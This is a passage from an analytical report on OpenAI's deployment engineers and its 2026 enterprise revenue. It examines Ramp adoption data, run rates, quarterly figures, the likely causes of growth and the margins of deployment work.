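Mahesh Kumar argued in TechRadar that companies should judge deployment engineers partly by whether customers can manage without them afterwards. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of its customers do. There also seems to be no public account of a customer switching suppliers after working with OpenAI's engineers, which would be the clearest test of how easy it is to leave.

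### Work that may not carry over

Kumar also warned that the technology cannot scale if every deployment remains custom work that depends on individual engineers. Customers would face long waits and high prices, and OpenAI would find it harder to profit from the service.

OpenAI says its engineers' custom work led to products such as its Agent SDK (tools for programmers who build agents) and software for testing how reliable models are. ZenML's summary also lists Swarm and Agent Kit.

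These products exist, so some of the work has probably carried over. But OpenAI would have needed tools for building agents anyway, and it has not shown how much of their design came from customer projects. A better measure would be how many engineer-weeks similar deployments take. If the first bank needed 60 and the fifth needed 20, customers could see that later deployments were benefiting from earlier work. OpenAI does not seem to have published such figures.

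BBVA's credit tool shows why only part of a project is likely to be reusable. An insurer could also use agents to check other agents, but its records and rules would be different, and its own experts would have to decide what counts as a right answer. If engineers spend most of their time on the work specific to each customer, better products will shorten projects only slightly.

### Agents that do the integration themselves

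AI may eventually do much of the engineers' work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) described AI as an alternative to replacing old banking systems or connecting them one by one. Its example was an employee who reads a balance on a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. If an agent can use both screens as the employee does, an engineer may not have to connect the two systems.

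According to Eastwood, Demirer and his co-authors also expect improvements in AI to ease some of the bottlenecks they found. Their data begin in 2022, and today's agents are much more capable than most of the tools in the study. The 30 per cent rise in releases may therefore understate what developers can achieve now.

AI companies are still investing in people. In October 2026, Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg agreed to create a company that will place consultants and engineers in European businesses (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises*, 2026). Anthropic knows what its unreleased models can do, so this is some evidence that it does not expect them to make these engineers unnecessary very soon. It could also be using engineers to win customers before its competitors do, while planning to use fewer of them later.

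More capable agents can also take more work to deploy. Md Nur, who interviewed Jarvis, wrote that deployment would soon get harder as companies moved from systems that answer questions to agents that complete whole workflows. If a chatbot misreads a loan application, it gives an analyst a bad summary, but an agent that makes the same mistake might approve the loan, so the bank has more to decide and test before launch.

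The job is therefore more likely to change than to disappear in the near future. Suppose a 26-week project is 60 per cent programming and 40 per cent interviews, decisions and testing with the customer's staff. If agents cut the programming time by nine-tenths, the project would take about 12 weeks, nearly all of it spent working with people. Each engineer could then serve about twice as many customers, so OpenAI would need fewer engineers only if demand less than roughly doubled.

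## The goal of earning half of revenue from businesses

OpenAI met its goal of earning about half of its revenue from businesses well before the end of 2026. On 14 August, Sarah Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. Deployment staff are one way to win more business, but OpenAI and the Deployment Company had only about 340 that month.

### Why OpenAI wanted more business customers

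Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. In November, Friar said OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one subscriber for every 12 users, according to *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. OpenAI still has to pay for the computing power that nonsubscribers use.

Advertising brings in some money from people who don't subscribe. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were earning at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year, The Next Web reported. That was only about 2.5 per cent of the company's revenue.

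There is a limit to how much one subscriber will spend. If consumers brought in half of OpenAI's $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, each subscriber brought in about $17 a month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that the median American business in its data spent a similar amount, $16.32 per employee a month, on AI from all suppliers. But the top 1 per cent of businesses typically spent $10,200 per employee. A few businesses that use AI very heavily can therefore bring in more revenue than a large number of ordinary ones.

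Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) called enterprise adoption a key measure for investors as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

### What Ramp's figures measure

Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, the payments company whose data an OpenAI spokesperson criticised in March. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reported that Anthropic won about 70 per cent of head-to-head contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. That is about 2.3 wins for every loss, somewhat below the "three times as often" given in accounts of the Financial Times article. The figure is also easy to misread as "70 per cent more likely", which would mean Anthropic won only 63 per cent of the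 contests. OpenAI still had more business customers overall then.

Ramp's monthly index gives the percentage of businesses on its system that paid each AI company. A firm that pays OpenAI $20 counts as much as one that pays $2 million. The index covers more than 70,000 American businesses and includes both card and bill payments, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. The OpenAI spokesperson's objection about credit cards is only partly right, because the index also counts contracts that clients pay by invoice through Ramp.

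Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, pointed out that the Ramp index leaves out large companies that manage their spending through other suppliers, such as American Express, and overrepresents technology firms because Ramp's card is popular in Silicon Valley. The index probably also misses customers who buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, since they pay Microsoft. BBVA and the Japanese payments company are based outside the United States, so the index is a poor guide to the kind of customer that deployment engineers work with.

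Kharazian reported in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April. Anthropic has stayed ahead since. The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April (older method) | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | Nearly 40% | Nearly 44% |
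| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's jump between April and May came from a change in Ramp's method. Under the new method, OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points that month. From May to October, OpenAI gained about one point and Anthropic gained nearly four.

Not all of Anthropic's gains are losses for OpenAI, because many businesses use both. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of businesses that used either company used both. The October figures also show an overlap. The two companies' shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both. SpaceXAI, a newer competitor, reached 6.3 per cent in October, up from 4.1 per cent a month earlier.

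The index is also a weak guide to revenue, because 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn on Ramp. OpenAI's share of businesses was flat in October, yet those businesses spent 2.1 per cent more on its tokens than in September, while spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5 per cent. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI models are usually priced by the token.) OpenAI could therefore miss out on many new customers and still increase its enterprise revenue quickly.

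### What counts as enterprise revenue

Enterprise revenue is OpenAI's income from businesses rather than individual consumers. The company does not appear to have published a more exact definition, but its executives' remarks give a fairly good idea of what it includes.

In April, Dresser said that enterprise made up more than 40 per cent of revenue, then gave figures for the coding agent Codex, which had 3 million weekly users, and the API, which handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute. In November, Friar attributed the growth of the enterprise business to coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, OpenAI's agents for businesses. Enterprise revenue therefore almost certainly includes what businesses pay for Codex and the API.

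Small-business plans probably count too. OpenAI's 2025 total of 3 million business subscribers covered its Enterprise, Team and Edu plans, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI hits 3 million business subscribers*, and Team was the plan for smaller groups. Friar also mentioned small and medium-sized businesses while discussing enterprise growth in November. She said this business grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, according to the summary of her Wall Street Journal interview in 杨 (2026), *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. 财联社 reports only that it grew faster than in those quarters.

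The hardest case to classify is a freelance programmer who uses Codex for work through a personal ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI may well count that as consumer revenue. If 5 million people like this each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $1.2 billion a year, or 3 per cent of $40 billion. How OpenAI classifies that revenue could determine whether the enterprise share reaches half.

#### Half of revenue and parity with consumers

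Accounts of the March report described the goal as earning half of all revenue from businesses, while Dresser described it in April as earning as much from businesses as from consumers. The two goals are the same only if all revenue is counted as either business or consumer revenue.

Advertising is the most likely reason that enterprise revenue could equal consumer revenue without reaching half of the total. If OpenAI earned $40 billion a year, counted $1 billion of advertising as a third category and split the rest equally, enterprise and consumers would each bring in $19.5 billion, or 48.75 per cent of the total. If advertising made up $10 billion of a $50 billion total, each would bring in 40 per cent.

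OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it counts advertising as enterprise or consumer revenue. Consumer is more likely, because the adverts appear in ChatGPT and depend on its individual users, although OpenAI could count the money as enterprise revenue because advertisers are businesses. Friar described revenue in November as half enterprise and half consumer, which suggests that advertising is not a third category, although she was probably rounding.

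According to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report on the shareholder meeting, Friar said most of the company's revenue now came from enterprise customers. If so, OpenAI had met both versions of the goal by August.

### How the share passed half

Friar told the shareholders that OpenAI "entered the year at 60-40", with consumers bringing in the larger share of revenue. On 8 April, Dresser said enterprise made up more than 40 per cent of revenue and that she expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. Friar had made the same forecast to CNBC earlier in 2026. Enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by 14 August, about four and a half months earlier than forecast.

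Much of the final rise came in July. In *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, 杨 reported that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI's run rate rose 20 per cent from June to July and its enterprise business grew 32 per cent. IT之家 reported the 20 per cent as consumer growth, but according to both Friar's conference remarks and The Next Web's account, it was growth in the total.

With those growth rates, an enterprise share of 45.5 per cent in June would have become 50 per cent in July:

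45.5% × 1.32 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 50%

So enterprise must already have been at about 45 per cent in June if it overtook consumers in July.

#### The sum behind the shares

A run rate is revenue over a short recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $2 billion in a month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned much less in the months before.

OpenAI finished 2025 with a run rate above $20 billion, a figure from Friar that CreatiAI's *OpenAI Breaks $20 Billion Barrier* (2026) repeated. Combining the run rates with the shares gives approximate amounts for each side of the business:

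| Date | Run rate | Enterprise | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | $40 billion | More than $20 billion | Less than $20 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | About $25 billion | About $25 billion |

By August, enterprise revenue had grown by a factor of at least 2.5 and consumer revenue by a factor of at most 1.67. Enterprise customers provided at least $12 billion of the $20 billion in revenue OpenAI had added. By the end of September, enterprise revenue had roughly tripled since the start of the year, and consumer revenue had doubled.

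Consumer and enterprise revenue both grew quickly. Total revenue matters because the enterprise share can also rise when consumer revenue falls. If consumer revenue had fallen from $12 billion to $8 billion and enterprise revenue had stayed at $8 billion, OpenAI would have reached its goal even though its total revenue had shrunk.

The $40 billion was double the figure at the end of 2025. The Next Web described it as roughly double the figure of a year earlier, but OpenAI's run rate was only $10 billion in June 2025, according to Digital Watch.

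#### Checking it against quarterly revenue

Quarterly revenue is a useful check on the run rates because OpenAI has already earned it. Its revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

These totals are a little lower than the run rates suggest. If July had brought in a twelfth of $40 billion and September a twelfth of $50 billion, with August halfway between, the quarter would have totalled about $11.3 billion. OpenAI told investors that it "ended" September at roughly $50 billion, so its run rates may describe the pace in the last days of a month, which in a fast-growing company is higher than the month's average.

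Friar's growth figures for the third quarter can also be checked. She said that enterprise revenue doubled from the second quarter and consumer revenue rose 20 per cent. If E is enterprise revenue in the second quarter and C is consumer revenue, both in billions of dollars:

E + C = 6.7

2E + 1.2C = 10

The solution is E = 2.45 and C = 4.25. With these values, enterprise would have made up 49 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, which fits "half each". But it would have made up only 37 per cent in the second quarter, when Dresser had already put it above 40 per cent.

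Rounding probably explains the conflict. If "doubled" meant growth of 90 per cent, enterprise would have made up 42 per cent of revenue in the second quarter and 53 per cent in the third, which is consistent with everything Friar and Dresser said. The enterprise share is therefore only slightly above half, and a good quarter for ChatGPT subscriptions could bring it back below half.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put the run rate higher, at nearly $70 billion in late September. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributed part of the difference to accounting. According to the research firm Sacra, when a partner such as Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, OpenAI records only the share it keeps for certain sales. A gross figure would also include the partner's share. But partners would have to keep $20 billion a year to explain the whole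 gap, which seems far too much for a company that earns half its revenue from consumers. The $50 billion figure is more reliable because OpenAI gave it to investors and Friar repeated it publicly.

#### The distance to Anthropic

OpenAI met its goal but did not catch up with Anthropic, its main rival. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, more than three times the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI earned from businesses. The gap looks larger than it is because Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay through cloud partners.

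OpenAI's enterprise business grew by 90 to 100 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Anthropic. But Anthropic added more in dollars, as its quarterly revenue rose by about $5.4 billion and OpenAI's enterprise revenue rose by about $2.5 billion.

Friar said that Anthropic's success had shown her the value of selling through several cloud companies. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's Azure had largely prevented it from doing so. She expects those sales to be an important source of growth in 2027.

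### How much the deployment staff contributed

Fees for the deployment staff can't have changed businesses' share of revenue much. If customers paid $40,000 a month for each of the 340 people, the fees would total about $163 million a year, less than 1 per cent of an enterprise run rate of $20 billion.

They could have had a larger effect by getting customers to use more of OpenAI's models. But if they worked with 90 customers at a time, each customer would have had to spend about $133 million more a year to account for the $12 billion rise in enterprise revenue. A few very large companies might spend that much, but 90 almost certainly didn't. The Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers in late July, so its 200 people could have contributed little to a milestone that OpenAI passed by 14 August.

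The in-house team more plausibly contributed to this goal. Some of the projects it began in 2025 may have reached production in 2026, and customers would then start paying for heavy daily use. If the ambassadors in the March report belong mainly to the larger Technical Success team, counting only forward deployed engineers also understates the ambassadors' effect.

Growth seems to have come largely from customers spending more. OpenAI (2026) counted more than two million business customers in August, twice as many as a year earlier, while its enterprise revenue had grown at least 2.5 times in less than eight months. Engineers who help customers move from a pilot to production would produce that pattern, as would programmers who use Codex all day.

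#### Codex and new models

Codex is probably the strongest rival explanation. According to Dresser, its use grew more than fivefold between the start of the year and early April. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Programmers can usually install a coding tool and judge its work themselves, so they need an outside engineer less than a claims department does.

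The customers that spend the most are also the least likely to need help deploying AI. Kharazian described the top 1 per cent as largely technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Most of them presumably have engineers who can connect a model to their systems.

New models made OpenAI's products more attractive to these customers. According to Сизов, Kharazian wrote in August that developers were increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credited newer models and enterprise products for the revenue growth. Bloomberg cited new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. In November, Friar cited coding, cybersecurity and Dots.

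None of them named deployment engineers. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because engineers may have helped deploy the agents on those lists. An executive speaking to investors would also rather credit a product that can grow without more staff.

#### Price cuts

A price cut increases revenue only if usage grows by a larger percentage than the price falls. Kharazian found that the average price of tokens fell by 21 per cent in one month in the autumn, though some of that may have come from customers choosing cheaper models. If OpenAI cut a price by that much, customers would need to use about 27 per cent more tokens to keep revenue the same.

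Friar told shareholders in August that customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing" to looking at the cost of the intelligence they got. In September she said OpenAI was undercutting open-source rivals on cost and moving into specialised industries (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*). Those rivals had taken little business from OpenAI by then. In June only 5.8 per cent of the AI-buying businesses on Ramp used platforms that supply open-source models, and 85.8 per cent of those that did also paid OpenAI.

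Price cuts may have had more effect on OpenAI's competition with Anthropic. In May, Kharazian wrote that Codex did the same tasks as Anthropic's coding tool for less money, and that switching between them cost very little. A business that already pays both companies can move work to the cheaper one in an afternoon, without a visit from an engineer.

#### Evidence from working hours and customer service

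Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business use of AI, like other company card spending, was steady from Monday to Friday and much lower at weekends. The weekend share was not growing either. Agents running without supervision should be active at weekends too, so employees apparently still direct most of the work.

This makes it less likely that large automated systems of the kind deployment engineers build caused the growth. It is not conclusive, because Ramp's data leave out many of the largest companies and some agents have less to do at weekends. An insurer's agent, for example, might process claim letters only on days when the post arrives.

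The growth in customer service is more encouraging for the engineers. Customer success and support departments accounted for 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. OpenAI's engineers work in this area when they deploy Presence. But Ramp's figure covers all suppliers, and many of these businesses may have bought a ready-made chatbot. Most of the rise also probably came too late to explain why OpenAI was earning more than half of its revenue from businesses by mid-August.

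Codex, better models and lower prices are therefore more likely to be the main causes. Deployment staff may have contributed a great deal at a few large customers, but the public figures can't show how much.

### Data that would show the engineers' effect

OpenAI could estimate the effect from its own billing records. It would need each customer's monthly spending on each product, the date engineers arrived, and the prices the customer paid. It would also need to compare these customers with similar ones that received no engineers, because spending rose quickly almost everywhere in 2026.

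Suppose 20 banks with engineers increased their average spending from $10 million to $18 million a year, while 20 similar banks without engineers increased theirs from $10 million to $15 million. New models and lower prices affected both groups, so the best estimate of the engineers' contribution is $3 million a year per bank. Anyone looking only at the first group might credit the engineers with the full $8 million increase.

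The comparison would fail if OpenAI had sent its engineers to the banks that already had the most ambitious plans. It probably does something like this, since Jarvis wants his team to choose problems with large benefits. If OpenAI had a waiting list, it could avoid this bias by choosing at random which banks to help first.

A breakdown by product would also help show whether deployment staff caused the enterprise growth. They could not have caused it if most of it came from Codex subscriptions at companies that had never met an OpenAI engineer. The case for their role would be much stronger if the growth came from API use in systems they had built. OpenAI's eventual prospectus may separate enterprise from consumer revenue, but companies rarely publish details such as spending by individual customers.

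A newer way of charging could provide some of this evidence. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. If an agent takes 100,000 conversations a month and OpenAI earns $1 for each one the agent resolves, an engineer's changes that raise the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent would increase monthly revenue from $50,000 to $70,000. OpenAI could see the value of that work in the next bill, provided it had not changed the model at the same time.

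### Whether the engineers pay for themselves

Services usually earn lower profit margins than software. A software company can sell another copy of a program at little extra cost, but a company that sells engineers' time has to pay more engineers to serve more customers. Margins on AI models fall somewhere between the two, because every answer uses computing power.

OpenAI has not published a margin for its deployment work. Its adjusted operating margin for the whole company was −109 per cent in the third quarter, according to documents the Wall Street Journal saw, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The margin improved from −150 per cent in the second quarter, although the loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15 per cent.

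The engineers' pay accounts for very little of OpenAI's loss. At $300,000 each, 340 people would cost about $102 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what the company lost in that one quarter. The return promised to the Deployment Company's investors could reach $700 million a year and may cost far more than the engineers.

#### The case for low margins

Defenders of deployment work usually argue that customers go on to buy more of the main product. OpenAI can afford to lose money on a project if the customer then uses its models for years.

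Suppose three engineers spend six months with a customer and cost OpenAI $450,000. The customer pays $400,000 for their time, so OpenAI loses $50,000. Afterwards the customer spends $1 million a year on models, and OpenAI keeps 40 per cent of that after paying for computing power. OpenAI seems to earn back its loss in about six weeks.

That calculation is too generous if the customer would have spent $700,000 a year anyway. In that case, the engineers brought in only $300,000 of extra revenue a year, of which OpenAI keeps $120,000. OpenAI would recover the $50,000 in five months. If it had provided the engineers free, it would need nearly four years to recover the full $450,000.

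Relying on one customer for four years is risky because many businesses already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Falling prices add to the risk. If the price of tokens halved and the customer's use stayed the same, OpenAI would earn half as much from the system its engineers had built. The defence is strongest for customers whose use keeps growing after the engineers leave.

Charging for results could also improve OpenAI's margin on the models. In the example of 100,000 support conversations, suppose each conversation costs OpenAI 30 cents in computing power whether or not the agent resolves it. At a success rate of 50 per cent, OpenAI keeps $20,000 of its $50,000 in revenue. If the engineer raises the rate to 70 per cent, OpenAI keeps $40,000 of $70,000, doubling its profit from the same number of conversations. At a rate below 30 per cent, OpenAI would lose money.

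OpenAI may have become less patient about such returns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), published on 6 December, said the company reportedly wanted employees to focus on increasing short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. That favours business customers over free ChatGPT users, and projects that customers pay for straight away over six months of cheap engineering that might lead to more model use later.
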